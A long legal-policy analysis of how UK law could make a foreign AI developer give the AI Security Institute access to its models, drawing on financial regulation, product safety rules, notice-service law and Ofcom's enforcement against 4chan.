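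Several of the nine are foreign companies: Amazon's is from Luxembourg, Google's and Microsoft's are Irish, and BlackRock's and Bloomberg's are American. The Act does not say that a critical third party may be abroad, but the Treasury evidently thinks that providing important services to British firms is enough for a company to be designated.

With the cloud companies, however, it chose European subsidiaries rather than their American parents. The EU has a similar regime, and *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported doubts about how much control EU regulators would have over American cloud providers, even with some EU subsidiaries on the list. British regulators can require information from the rest of a designated company's group, using the power that applies to connected persons of a bank or insurer. Whether an American parent must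 answer from abroad is as uncertain under the UK regime as under the EU one.

The regulators can also direct a critical third party to do anything, or to stop doing anything, if they consider this necessary or expedient for their objectives. If a direction is meant to reduce a threat to the financial system, a company that obeys it in good faith is immune from damages. An AI statute could give hosts the same protection.

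But these powers exist to protect the financial system. Regulators may demand only the information they reasonably require for this regime, and the Treasury's press release, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, confirms that oversight covers the systemic services provided to the financial sector, not a company's wider operations. Regulators could ask Amazon's company how banks would cope if a popular model became unavailable on Bedrock. If most British banks relied on that model, regulators might also direct the company to let specialists test the model for faults that could disrupt payments. They would have no good reason to ask for another developer's unreleased model.

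The Treasury could designate the Delaware parent itself if enough banks depended on its models. The parent would then be regulated in its own right, but the regulators would still be concerned with the models that banks used.

### Duties on importers and distributors

Unlike the critical third parties regime, which makes a distributor answer for its own service, product safety law makes importers and distributors answer for somebody else's product. The General Product Safety Regulations 2005 treat the importer of a consumer product as its producer if the manufacturer has neither a base nor a representative in the country. A shop or other distributor has lighter duties. It must take due care, and must not supply a product if it knows, or should have realised from the information it has, that the product is dangerous.

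Under these rules, officials don't have to pursue a factory in another country. If a kettle from abroad catches fire, they can go to the British importer, which chose to bring it in and can demand safety documents from the factory before ordering again.

The 2005 Regulations also let an authority with reasonable grounds to suspect a breach issue a suspension notice, which forbids supply of the product for as long as the authority needs to organise safety checks. This is close to what AISI would want, except that the authority must already suspect a breach.

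The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 covers consumer products that connect to the internet or a network, such as phones and security cameras. Importers and distributors may not supply one in the UK unless a statement of compliance with the security rules accompanies it. This duty applies even when they have no reason to suspect a breach, but they only have to check that the statement is there, not inspect the product. They have further duties if they know or believe that the manufacturer has broken the rules. The maximum penalty is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

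Importers are an imperfect comparison for companies that resell AI. Officials can seize a kettle importer's stock, and the importer can test one kettle before selling the rest, whereas an AI reseller has only an account, and the model behind it can change overnight. But a marketplace that runs its own copy of a model is quite like an importer, since it has the product and profits from bringing it to British customers.

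### Testing through the UK marketplace

The marketplace that sells the example company's released models is a separate company with UK data centres. Officials could fairly easily send it a valid notice if it were a British company, or if the statute covered foreign companies that supply models in the UK.

Ordering a marketplace to open an account for AISI would achieve little, because AISI could buy one. AISI might gain more from an order to switch off the marketplace's own filters, or to keep an old version of a model available so that testers could repeat an experiment. But the marketplace could not remove the developer's safety training from the model's weights.

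Parliament could make a marketplace that serves customers from a British data centre give AISI white-box access to a released model. The marketplace must have a copy of the weights in that data centre, which may be the only place in the UK where the example company's weights are held. *Mackinnon* would not protect that copy. The Stored Communications Act would be a weaker obstacle than it was for the host, because the marketplace uses the model to serve its own customers, rather than holding it solely to store or process it for the developer. AISI could examine the model's internals on machines in Britain, without sending anyone to America or taking a copy away.

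The developer could fairly complain that it had trusted the marketplace with the weights so customers could use the model, not so a government could study it. The marketplace might lose other developers' business as a result. Parliament could limit this harm by restricting inspection to secure premises and forbidding officials to disclose what they learned, but some developers would still not take the risk.

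The Delaware parent could easily avoid a notice by telling the marketplace to delete the British copy and serve UK customers from Ireland. A hospital or bank that needed its data to stay in Britain would then lose access to the model, and AISI would lose its chance to inspect it. Officials could slow this down by forbidding the marketplace to delete anything after a notice arrived, but the parent would then keep its next model out of British data centres. And as long as the marketplace received models only at launch, a notice to it would not let AISI test them before release.

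### Withholding a model from sale until its developer gives access

The marketplace also offers the developer a way to reach British customers, so Parliament could use distributors to enforce a ban on supplying new models before AISI has access to them. The marketplace would check for a regulator's certificate that AISI had received access, as a shop checks for a statement of compliance.

Financial regulators already have a version of this power. If a critical third party breaks its duties, they can publish a notice that bans it from serving financial firms or attaches conditions to its services. They can also forbid firms from using those services, so a foreign supplier gains nothing by ignoring the ban. The regulators must first be satisfied that the notice will not itself threaten financial stability, and affected companies can challenge it in a tribunal. Under an AI statute, the breach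 would be a developer's refusal to give access, and distributors would then have to stop selling that developer's models.

A large marketplace negotiates a contract with each developer and could make access for AISI one of the terms, so it would have some influence over whether a developer refuses. An American court would also be more likely to enforce a promise between two companies than a demand from a foreign regulator. A small reseller has no such bargaining power and might object that it would lose sales because of a refusal it could not prevent, but it would lose only the new model and could keep selling the old ones. It should not face a penalty if it relied on a certificate that later turned out to be wrong.

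The more serious objection is that the Delaware parent sells through its own website. If the ban covered only distributors, British customers would buy from the website, and only the distributors that obeyed the ban would lose business. The ban would have to cover direct sales too. Officials might struggle to enforce that part in Delaware, but they could copy the financial regime and forbid certain customers to use an uncertified model. This would be practical for banks, hospitals and government departments, which regulators already supervise, but not for every small business, let alone every household.

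Requiring a certificate for each update would also cause delays. AISI is small and developers update their models constantly, so British customers would wait months for minor improvements. Parliament could limit the rule to models that are substantially more capable than the developer's last one, and let sales begin a fixed number of days after AISI received access, even if its tests were unfinished. Developers would then need to give access but not get approval, so AISI would need a separate power to hold back a model that it found dangerous.

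The United States would probably treat the rule as a barrier to trade. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, reports that talks on a technology deal restarted in February but remained stalled on Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules. One of the deal's original aims was to promote exports of AI models. The US has also threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes. The UK government could reply that the rule applied equally to Google DeepMind in London and asked for no more than American developers already give AISI voluntarily. This might not persuade the White House, which objected even to the voluntary tests in September.

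The rule would still not cover the example company's internal model, which no distributor will ever sell. Parliament could close that gap by withholding certificates from any developer that refused access to its internal models, but it would then be using sales to British customers as leverage over models that were never for sale. A developer might accept this to sell in the UK, which is a fairly large market, but it would be more likely to refuse if other countries started to demand the same.

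## Serving a notice outside the UK, and requiring a UK representative

Officials would have to deliver the notice to whichever company Parliament made responsible for giving access. Delivery is separate from territorial reach. In *KBR*, the SFO handed its notice to an executive in London but still lost, because its power did not cover the company. Conversely, a statute might cover the Delaware parent but require officials to leave notices at a UK office. The parent has no UK office of its own, so it could argue that it never received a valid notice and that no deadline or penalty applied.

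### Four sets of service rules

Section 208 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* applies to all of Ofcom's notices under that Act. FSMA lets ministers make rules for delivering documents, including to recipients abroad. Most of these rules are in *The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Service of Notices) Regulations 2001*. Section 1139 of the *Companies Act 2006* is a general rule that covers, among others, foreign companies with a registered branch or other "establishment" in the UK.

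The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* lets ministers give telecoms operators a technical capability notice, which requires them to maintain the ability to help with interception and other warrants. Ministers can give the notice to an operator abroad and require it to act abroad, so this is the closest of the four to an access notice.

| Rules | How officials may deliver a notice | Will a UK office do? | When it counts as received |
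| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online Safety Act, for providers of regulated services | By hand, post or email, or by leaving it at a suitable address in any country | Yes, if Ofcom reasonably believes the notice will reach a director or other officer there | Email: 48 hours after sending. Post: when the letter would normally arrive. The company can try to prove otherwise |
| FSMA regulations | To a senior person, or by leaving it at the proper address, post, fax or other electronic means | Usually, if it is the company's own registered or principal office | Left at the address or sent electronically: next business day. Post: second business day after posting to a UK address, fifth after posting to an address abroad |
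| Companies Act, for foreign companies with a registered UK establishment | By leaving it at a UK address or posting it there | Yes, if nobody in the UK is authorised to accept documents, or service on that person fails | Post: when the letter would normally arrive |
| Investigatory Powers Act, technical capability notices | By electronic or other means, or by delivery in the UK | Yes, or any UK place where the operator does business if it has no principal office here | No set time |

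Ofcom's rules are the most convenient for officials. If a provider publishes a contact email address, Ofcom can serve notices there, whether or not anyone senior reads the messages. Ofcom needs reasonable grounds to think its email will reach the provider or one of its officers only if no address is published. If an AI statute copied this, a developer could miss a deadline because the notice was sitting in a customer support inbox, though officials would presumably also send copies elsewhere to get an answer.

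Section 208 also lets Ofcom leave a provider's notice at any address where it reasonably expects one of the provider's officers to see the notice, even if the provider doesn't own or rent the building. Under an AI statute with the same rule, officials could leave a notice for the Delaware parent at its London subsidiary's office if staff there would forward it. The subsidiary would not have to comply with the notice, because the parent would still be the addressee.

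The FSMA regulations are more old-fashioned but give officials more certainty about dates. They originally set a date of receipt only for post within the UK and to other countries in the European Economic Area. A 2019 amendment extended the five-business-day rule to post anywhere outside the UK. Unlike Ofcom's rules, the regulations make no exception for a company that can prove a letter arrived late. A letter to Delaware may well take more than five business days, so an AI statute would be fairer with that exception.

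Under the Companies Act, a document left at a foreign company's UK branch can concern any part of its business. The High Court confirmed this for legal claims in *Teekay Tankers Ltd v STX Offshore & Shipping Co* (2014), where the claim had nothing to do with the UK establishment. By the same reasoning, officials could leave a notice about a model in California at a UK branch. The rule wouldn't help with the example company, since its London subsidiary is not a branch, but it would help if the parent opened its own London office and registered it.

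The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* is the most flexible about where and how a notice can be given. Section 85 even lets officials orally notify a foreign operator that it must provide communications data, such as records of who contacted whom. Ministers must consult an operator before giving it a technical capability notice, so the operator should already expect it. Ministers can give these notices to operators abroad, but section 255 lets them enforce a notice there through civil proceedings only if it relates to certain powers, such as interception.

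### Whether delivery abroad infringes another state's sovereignty

A foreign government may object to the delivery itself. In 1977 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a competition and consumer regulator, was investigating the fibreglass insulation industry. It sent a subpoena, a legal demand for documents, by registered post to the Paris headquarters of Saint-Gobain, a French company. It also delivered copies in the United States to the New York office of the company's delegate, the home of the delegate's daughter, and a Washington lawyer who represented the company in a related case.

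The federal appeals court in Washington first rejected the three American deliveries. The French embassy then protested about the fourth, and the court rejected that delivery too in *Federal Trade Commission v. Compagnie De Saint-Gobain-Pont-a-Mousson* (1980). The judges distinguished between informing a foreign company that it has been sued, which leaves it free to decide what to do, and compelling it with a subpoena, which carries a threat of punishment. Delivering a subpoena in Paris was therefore an exercise of American power on French territory, which the court considered a breach of international law. Using the post made matters worse because it bypassed the French authorities. The FTC's statute did not mention delivery abroad, and the court would not infer that Congress had authorised this method.

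An access notice would also be a demand backed by penalties, so the Delaware parent could cite an American court against it. English judges have taken a different view, at least in tax cases. Pinsent Masons reports that in *Jimenez*, Lord Justice Leggatt did not accept that posting HMRC's notice to someone in a foreign state violated that state's sovereignty. Lord Justice Patten added that HMRC did not claim it could directly enforce its penalties abroad, but he did not conclude that this made sending the notice useless.

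An American developer backed by the US government would resemble Saint-Gobain much more than Jimenez, who was British. In both cases, though, the court was interpreting a statute that did not mention delivery abroad, and an English court would follow a clause that clearly allowed it. Such a clause would not bind an American judge or stop the US government from protesting. 4chan has already objected to how Ofcom served its notices.

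Delivering the notice in the UK would avoid this objection. But the FTC's failures in New York and Washington show that officials can't serve just anyone connected with the company, so the statute has to specify whose receipt counts as service on the company.

### The Hague Service Convention

Another way to avoid offence is to ask the other country to deliver the document. Under the 1965 *Convention on the service abroad of judicial and extrajudicial documents* (usually called the Hague Service Convention), each member state has a central authority that receives documents from other members and arranges delivery. The Convention also allows delivery by post if the receiving state has not objected, and the United States has not. It covers some documents from public authorities as well as those from courts, but only in "civil or commercial matters".

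The drafters left that phrase undefined, and states still disagree about it. *Civil or Commercial Matters* (2024), a paper by the staff of the Hague Conference (HCCH), which is responsible for the Convention, reports that 12 of 47 states responding to a survey had found the phrase's scope difficult to interpret. Most of those 12 were unsure about administrative matters.

Common law countries, such as the UK and the United States, generally treat everything that is not criminal as civil or commercial. On that view, an access notice with only civil penalties is within the Convention. Many civil law countries, such as France and Germany, separate private law from public law and exclude administrative demands. They would probably exclude an access notice, because the state issues it under its public powers.

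HCCH finds broad support for treating competition cases as "civil or commercial", but some states exclude cases that a government brings as a regulator. The paper also records that states remain divided over administrative matters and market regulation. In 1989 the members agreed that the phrase should have its own international meaning, not one set by the law of the sending or receiving state alone. They have since recommended interpreting it liberally, by considering the nature of the claim as well as who is making it.

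The Convention's wording slightly supports a liberal reading because it does not expressly exclude administrative matters. EU rules on serving documents between member states do, according to UIHJ's *Toolkit on service of documents in the EU*. But states are divided over regulators' demands in market investigations, which are probably the closest comparison to an access notice. Between Britain and the United States, the argument that the Convention covers a civil access notice is fairly good. It would be much weaker if refusal were a crime, because all sides agree that the Convention does not cover criminal matters.

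Even if the Convention applied, it might not help officials much. A receiving state can refuse to deliver a document that it thinks would infringe its sovereignty or security, and the White House might object on those grounds to a demand to test an unreleased American model. If the American authorities did deliver the document, they would not have to help get an answer. At a 1978 meeting, delegates noted that states were stricter about helping to collect evidence than about delivering documents, because collecting evidence involves them in somebody else's case.

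The Convention applies only when a document has to be sent abroad. In *Volkswagenwerk v Schlunk* (1988), an American claimant served papers for the German carmaker on its American subsidiary. The US Supreme Court held that the claimant did not need to use the Convention, because Illinois law treated the subsidiary as the parent's agent for receiving the papers. The United States would therefore have weak grounds to object if Britain made American developers accept notices through a representative in London.

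### The duty to nominate a representative

The UK already requires some foreign technology companies to nominate a UK representative. Under the NIS Regulations, an online marketplace, search engine or cloud provider with its head office abroad must do so if it offers its services in the UK, unless it is a small business. It must also give the Information Commissioner the representative's name and contact details.

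The *Network and Information Systems (Amendment etc.) (EU Exit) (No. 2) Regulations 2019*, which introduced this duty, define a representative as a person or company established in the UK that can act for the provider in relation to its obligations. According to an explanatory memorandum reproduced by Better Regulation, the Commissioner or the intelligence agency GCHQ should be able to contact the representative instead of or as well as the provider. An AI statute should go further and state that a notice delivered to the representative counts as delivered to the developer. Otherwise the developer could argue that its representative was only a point of contact.

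The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would apply a similar duty to managed service providers. Taylor Wessing explains that managed service providers and digital service providers established abroad would have to register and nominate a representative within three months of coming under the regime. A developer that was only a critical supplier would need an equivalent duty, or its regulator might have no UK address for serving notices on it.

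Article 54 of the EU AI Act is closer to what an access regime would need. It requires a company outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before putting a general-purpose AI model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) on the market there. Developers that publish a model's weights and certain other information under an open licence are exempt, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

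Besides receiving letters, the representative must check that the developer has prepared the required technical documents and met its other duties. It must keep a copy of the documents for ten years, give officials the information they need to check compliance, and cooperate with them in any action they take over the model. If it has reason to think the developer is breaking its duties, it must resign and tell the EU's AI Office why. Resigning protects the representative and alerts officials, but it leaves officials without a representative to deal with when they most need one.

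| | NIS Regulations now | Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Article 54 of the EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline for appointment | Three months | Three months | Before the model goes on the EU market |
| Main role | Acts for the provider and deals with the regulator | Much the same | Checks and keeps documents, answers officials, cooperates over the model |
| Can officials fine the representative for the company's breach? | No express power | Apparently not | No express power for general-purpose models |
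| Maximum fine on the company for not appointing one | Probably £1 million | Probably £10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

The maximum fine for failing to nominate a representative under the current NIS Regulations is uncertain, because the higher limits apply only to listed breaches and this does not appear to be one of them. Ignoring an information notice does not appear to be listed either. Taylor Wessing gives failure to register as an example of a less serious breach under the Bill, and failure to nominate a representative would probably count as one too. The firm also says regulators could fine a company up to £100,000 a day while a breach continued.

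It is less clear whether representatives would themselves be liable. The EU AI Act allows fines on the representatives of companies that make high-risk AI systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, but its fines over general-purpose models are for the developers. English courts are also reluctant to hold a representative liable for the company it represents. In *Rondon v LexisNexis* (2021), a man sued the UK representative of an American company under data protection law over the company's handling of his data. The High Court struck out the claim because the law had not made representatives liable in the company's place. If Parliament wanted an AI developer's representative to be liable, it would have to say so expressly.

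### A representative for the example company

If the Delaware parent's sale of its models over the internet counts as cloud computing, which is arguable, the parent should already have a representative under the NIS Regulations. That representative's role is limited to cyber security, so the parent would need to widen the role or appoint another representative for access notices. This would not be a heavy burden. If the parent sells its models in the EU, it already has to appoint a representative there with more demanding duties.

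A UK representative would solve the delivery problem almost completely. Officials could leave the notice at a London address, know when the time limit started, and avoid arguments about the Hague Convention or about sending official demands to American territory. The parent company could still argue that the demand itself interfered with American authority, because the work of complying would have to happen in the United States.

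The parent could appoint its London subsidiary as its representative, but it could equally choose a law firm, or a company that does this work for hundreds of foreign businesses. Such a firm might have no access to any of the parent's models. Unless the statute required more, it would forward the notice to the parent and wait for instructions. If the parent refused to comply, officials would have nothing to test at the representative's office, and the representative's money would not belong to the parent.

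A duty to nominate a representative also depends on the statute applying to the developer. Under the developer-based rule, the parent would need a representative because of its British sales, and that representative could receive notices about the new and internal models too. A developer with no connection to Britain would have no duty to appoint anyone. A developer that planned to ignore access notices could ignore this duty as well, so officials would still need another way to serve notices. Ofcom's email rule would work as a fallback. The NIS Regulations go further and let regulators serve certain information notices by publishing them.

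Parliament could make the representative more useful by borrowing from Article 54 and requiring the parent to keep copies of its safety test results in London, including results for unreleased models. Officials could then read those results even if the parent refused to cooperate further, though they would see only what the parent had chosen to record. The parent might reasonably worry about leaving its secrets with an outside firm, but it could appoint its own subsidiary instead.

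Making representatives liable for a developer's fines would push developers the same way. Few law firms would risk a fine based on an AI company's worldwide turnover unless the developer gave them a large deposit. Most developers with a British subsidiary would therefore have to appoint it, and officials would gain a representative with staff and perhaps some money. But a small foreign developer with no subsidiary might find nobody willing to act for it, and could have to leave the British market even if it was happy to let AISI test its models.

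A better rule would require the developer to give its representative the authority and technical means to open an account for AISI on any model the statute covered. The representative would not need a copy of the weights. The parent company could still disable the account from the United States, but it would then be refusing access itself and could not claim that the notice was lost or that its representative lacked the power to act.

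## What happens when a company abroad refuses

A company can ignore a notice even if it is valid and properly served. The message board 4chan has refused to answer Ofcom's information notices since April 2025. Its case is the best guide to what a UK regulator can do about an American company with no property or staff in Britain.

### Ofcom's notices to 4chan

Ofcom began sending notices to 4chan on 26 March 2025, according to PPC Land's *US websites sue UK regulator over Online Safety Act enforcement*. On 14 April it used an information notice to request 4chan's written assessment of the risks from illegal content. It used another to request 4chan's worldwide revenue, which affects the maximum fine.

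According to 4chan, the April notice warned of the maximum fine, arrest and up to two years in prison. But the Act does not impose prison simply for failing to reply.

Ofcom issued a provisional decision on 12 August. 4chan replied that the First Amendment's protection of free speech entitled it to refuse, and that Ofcom had not served its notices properly. A later US court opinion, excerpted in Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026), describes these exchanges. Ofcom then fined 4chan five times.

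| Date | Reason | Fine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Not answering two information notices | £20,000 |
| From 14 October 2025 | Still not answering them | £6,000 |
| March 2026 | No effective age checks to keep children from pornography | £450,000 |
| March 2026 | No adequate assessment of the risks from illegal content | £50,000 |
| March 2026 | Information missing from its terms of service | £20,000 |

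4chan does not appear to have paid any of its £546,000 in fines. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026), who runs Ofcom's online safety work, said that only two providers had paid their fines by 6 October. Those fines totalled £135,000, so 4chan can't be one of the two.

The fines for ignoring the notices were small. The £6,000 came from a daily penalty of £100, which Ofcom capped at 60 days because it thought this proportionate, according to its *Freedom of Information request* (2026). The CMA had charged BMW AG £15,000 a day for a similar refusal. 4chan's silence therefore doesn't show how a company would respond to a penalty near the legal maximum, but a larger fine would have been no easier to collect.

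### The lawsuit in Washington

4chan sued Ofcom in the federal court in Washington, D.C., on 27 August 2025, before Ofcom had fined it. The other claimant was the company behind Kiwi Farms, a discussion forum that had also received demands. They asked the court to declare, in effect, that the Online Safety Act was unenforceable against them, according to Inside Global Tech's *4chan and Kiwi Farms ask federal US court to declare unenforceability* (2025). They also sought permanent injunctions to stop Ofcom from enforcing it.

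Ofcom replied that the court could not hear the case. Under the US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, people generally can't sue a foreign state or its agencies in American courts unless an exception applies, such as the one for commercial activity. In *The Ofcom Files*, Preston Byrne (2025), 4chan's lawyer, thought this hypocritical because Ofcom treated US law as irrelevant when 4chan relied on it but kept its own rights under US law. But Ofcom could consistently maintain that British law governs services used in Britain and that American law decides whom people may sue in America.

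Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the lawsuit on 15 September 2026. *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) reports that he found Ofcom's conduct regulatory, not commercial, so the exception did not apply. He did not decide whether Ofcom's demands violated the First Amendment or whether Ofcom could collect its fines in America. He said the companies had used the courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield" and could raise their objections if Ofcom tried to collect there.

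A British body that sent access notices would probably have the same immunity. The argument for immunity would be stronger if ministers sent them, because a government department is more obviously part of the state than Ofcom is. The Delaware parent would then struggle to get an American ruling against a notice in advance, but it could still refuse to comply and wait for the British authorities to sue.

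### Why American courts would probably not help

Judge Contreras explained that Ofcom would probably have to enforce any judgment on such a claim in the United States, because 4chan said it had nothing elsewhere. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Preston Byrne, 2026) quotes two reasons the judge gave why an American court might refuse to enforce it.

American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that would violate the US Constitution. Contreras cited *Matusevitch v Telnikoff* (1995), in which a court refused to enforce a British libel judgment because it conflicted with the First Amendment.

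A court also need not enforce another country's penalties. The US Supreme Court's test in *Huntington v Attrill* (1892) was whether a law punishes an offence against the public or compensates a private person. Ofcom's fines punish companies and don't compensate anyone. Turning a fine into a debt through an English court would probably not change this, since an American judge could look at where the debt came from.

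Contreras's remarks were not part of his decision, and he said only that American courts are "not necessarily required" to enforce foreign penalties. A court could in principle choose to enforce one, but it would be unusual to do so over an American company's objections. Asking would also be a considerable risk for Ofcom, because losing would set a precedent for every other American company it had fined.

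An order to open a model to AISI would be harder still to enforce in America, because a judge would have to supervise, on behalf of a foreign government, what an American company did with its own computers. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, under which member states enforce some of each other's civil judgments, would not help. Unlike the Hague Service Convention, it expressly excludes administrative matters.

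The constitutional objection to a model test would be weaker than 4chan's. Ofcom wanted 4chan to assess illegal content, change its terms and check users' ages, all of which arguably affect what people can say or read. AISI would want to test a model in private and would not tell the developer what it could publish.

The developer could still argue that a notice forced it to speak. In *X Corp v Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make social networks report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. The same objection might apply to a notice requiring a written opinion on a model's dangers, but it would be weaker against one requiring only a login. The developer would have stronger arguments about trade secrets and the security of its weights.

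The weakness of the free speech argument might not matter much in practice, because an American court can refuse to collect a foreign penalty whatever it was for.

### What American law says now

Some American politicians want to go further and let companies sue foreign regulators. The GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act would remove the immunity that protected Ofcom, according to Preston Byrne, quoted in Tsai (2026), *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*. Both were still bills in October 2026. Contreras noted that Congress could allow such lawsuits.

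| Measure | Status | Effect on a UK access notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SPEECH Act 2010 (federal) | Law | None, because it covers only foreign defamation judgments |
| Uniform legislation on foreign money judgments (state) | Law in most states, including Delaware and California | Gives no right to enforce fines or other penalties |
| GRANITE Act (federal) | Bill in the House and Senate | Could expose the UK body to lawsuits, if a model test counted as censorship |
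| HOMEFRONT Act (federal) | Bill in the House | Much the same |
| State Department policy presented as fighting censorship | Temporarily blocked by a judge in July 2026 | Probably little, because the dispute concerns work on content moderation |

The judge in the State Department case thought a coalition of researchers would probably show that the policy unlawfully targeted people for their views and work, according to Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy*. The ruling limits how the US government may retaliate against individuals, but it does not help a foreign regulator collect a fine.

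None of the measures in the table would forbid the Delaware parent from cooperating with AISI, but Congress could pass a law that did. Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, which Parliament passed largely in response to American competition cases, lets ministers forbid British businesses from complying with certain foreign demands. Under an American version, the developer could not obey either government without breaking the other's law. In September 2026, the White House prevented cooperation without such a law, simply by asking.

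### Companies with more to lose

By 6 October 2026, Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million, and had collected less than 2% of the money. Two providers had paid, but Griffiths did not name them. He said Ofcom had concentrated on smaller services that posed particular risks, most of them overseas, and expected larger companies to be more likely to pay.

Nine providers had not paid. The political blog Guido Fawkes, which Tsai quotes, reported that four of them had blocked visitors from the UK and three had carried on unchanged. The other two presumably changed their sites but did not pay.

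Whether companies pay their fines is a poor measure of whether the Act works, because Ofcom mainly wants them to change what they do. In September 2026 a pornography provider introduced age checks. Ofcom (2026) announced this when it fined the provider £700,000 for previously lacking them and £30,000 for ignoring an information notice. British visitors were presumably worth more to the provider than the checks cost. Kiwi Farms, which had no presence in Britain, blocked British visitors instead, and Ofcom suspended its inquiry, according to Katten's *Dear Ofcom, your case is legally void*.

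Preston Byrne says that Ofcom has sent demands to about 200 American platforms and that only four refused, all of them Byrne's clients. If that is right, open defiance is rare even among companies that Ofcom would struggle to punish. The figure doesn't show that the rest obeyed, because some may have blocked British visitors or changed very little. 4chan could also defy Ofcom cheaply because its American lawyers worked for free.

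The largest companies have fought Ofcom in the London courts. The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Ofcom sent the three companies notices demanding detailed figures on content moderation, including how many users had seen harmful content. The companies, which all have offices and large advertising businesses in Britain, challenged the notices in the High Court and lost at the end of October. Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026) says they raised five grounds, including that the Act did not authorise the notices and that Ofcom had made up its mind in advance.

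While the case was in court, Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, told MPs that two Ofcom lawyers were facing 50 from the three companies, according to the transcript of the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026). He also said that X had changed its behaviour, and that Meta was engaging with Ofcom despite having sued it three times.

Ofcom won, but about eight months passed between the notices and the judgment. That delay may be tolerable for statistics on content moderation, but an AI developer could release its new model, and perhaps the next one, in the same time. An AI statute would therefore have to make developers comply while a challenge was pending, or require the courts to decide within a few days whether they must.

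### Injunctions, assets and managers

When a foreign company refuses, a regulator can start in its own country's civil courts, as section 204(4) of the *Online Safety Act 2023* allows Ofcom to do. If Ofcom obtained an injunction to enforce a final decision and the company disobeyed it, the court could punish the company for contempt, for instance by seizing its property in England. An injunction can therefore put more pressure on a company than a single fine, but only if the company has property in England that the court can seize.

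Collecting a fine is fairly easy when the company has UK assets. Griffiths explains that Ofcom would normally get a court judgment for the debt and then send bailiffs. If the company has none, Ofcom may have to work with foreign law enforcement and private specialists to find out who owns it and where its money is. Some providers have deliberately incorporated in places where company registers reveal little.

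The Delaware parent owns the shares in its London subsidiary, and shares in an English company are property in England. A court could place a charge on those shares to secure the fine and eventually order their sale. The parent would then lose its British business, although the buyer might get little more than an office lease, because the researchers could resign. The subsidiary's money belongs to the subsidiary, which would be liable for the parent's refusal only under rules like those on joint liability in Schedule 15.

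British customers may also owe the parent money. A court can order a customer in England to pay that debt to the parent's creditor, in this case the regulator. This could work for large business customers that pay by invoice, but not for consumers who pay in advance by card. The parent could soon require everyone else to pay in advance too.

The regulator could also pursue individuals. Under section 205 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, the offences for senior managers and directors cover conduct abroad, so a manager in California could commit an offence by failing to stop the company from ignoring a notice. British police couldn't arrest the manager there, and extradition from the United States requires an offence punishable by at least a year in prison in both countries. Failing to answer a notice carries only a fine under the Act, and refusing a British official's request is not a crime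 in America.

The practical risk of prosecution is to managers who live in London or visit it. That risk is limited, because SCL's *Ofcom provisionally finds suicide forum in breach of Online Safety Act* explains that either a fine or an order disrupting the company's business rules out prosecution. Ofcom appears to have given up the option of prosecuting 4chan over the unanswered notices when it fined the company in October 2025.

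### Cutting off payments and access

A regulator that can't punish a foreign company may be able to cut it off from British customers. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can ask a court for a service restriction order against businesses such as payment firms, or an access restriction order against internet providers or app stores. Neither order requires the foreign company's cooperation or a foreign court's help.

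Ofcom does not appear to have obtained either kind of order by early December 2026. It came closest with a suicide discussion forum that reports had linked to more than 130 deaths in the UK. After fining the forum's provider £950,000, Ofcom was preparing to ask a court for measures that might include blocking access, according to Antoniou of the University of Essex.

The forum itself then blocked visitors from the UK. Ofcom concluded that it no longer had grounds for an order, because the Act requires a continuing breach and covers a service only as it affects people in the UK. It considered asking for an order that would take effect automatically if the forum removed its block, but found that the Act did not allow one.

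Ofcom also can't get an order solely because a company hasn't paid a fine. Griffiths suggested that Parliament change this and let Ofcom seek orders in advance against sites that could easily return. He also wanted interim orders on reasonable suspicion of a breach, and orders that would extend to copies of a site without a new court application. Even then the process would be slow, he said, so Parliament might let Ofcom itself require urgent action from a provider.

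4chan is still open to British visitors and has apparently changed nothing, so Ofcom might have grounds for an order against it. Preston Byrne says 4chan has already accepted that it may be blocked, and points out that people can get round a block with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country.

A block would probably hurt an AI developer more than it would hurt 4chan. 4chan's users may use a VPN to get around the block, but a bank will not run its customer service on a model that a court has blocked. The Delaware parent also sells subscriptions, so an order against payment firms would stop much of its British income even if the website still worked.

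However, the Act's conditions would suit an access power poorly, because courts must consider the harm that a service is causing or might cause, and refusing to let AISI test a model doesn't prove that the model is harmful. An AI statute would have to make the refusal itself a ground for an order. As with revoking a registration, an order would do less damage if it covered only new models.

### The demand to Apple

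All these powers depend on ministers being willing to use them. The dispute with Apple shows that ministers can become less willing when the American government backs the company.

In January 2025, the Home Office secretly issued Apple a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act, demanding a way into the company's encrypted cloud storage. Apple has shops, staff and large revenues in Britain, so a fine or injunction would have been easy to enforce, but it still withdrew the encryption feature and challenged the notice.

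American officials treated the notice as an attack on their citizens' privacy, because it could have covered users anywhere. In August, Britain dropped the part of its demand that covered Americans. The press reported in October that the Home Office had issued a second notice in September, covering only British users.

The two governments could settle much of the argument by separating British users' data from everyone else's, but the example company's new model has no British part to separate. Any weakness AISI finds in the model will also be in the version that Americans will use. The closest equivalent to separating the data would be to limit the notice to black-box access, which excludes the weights.

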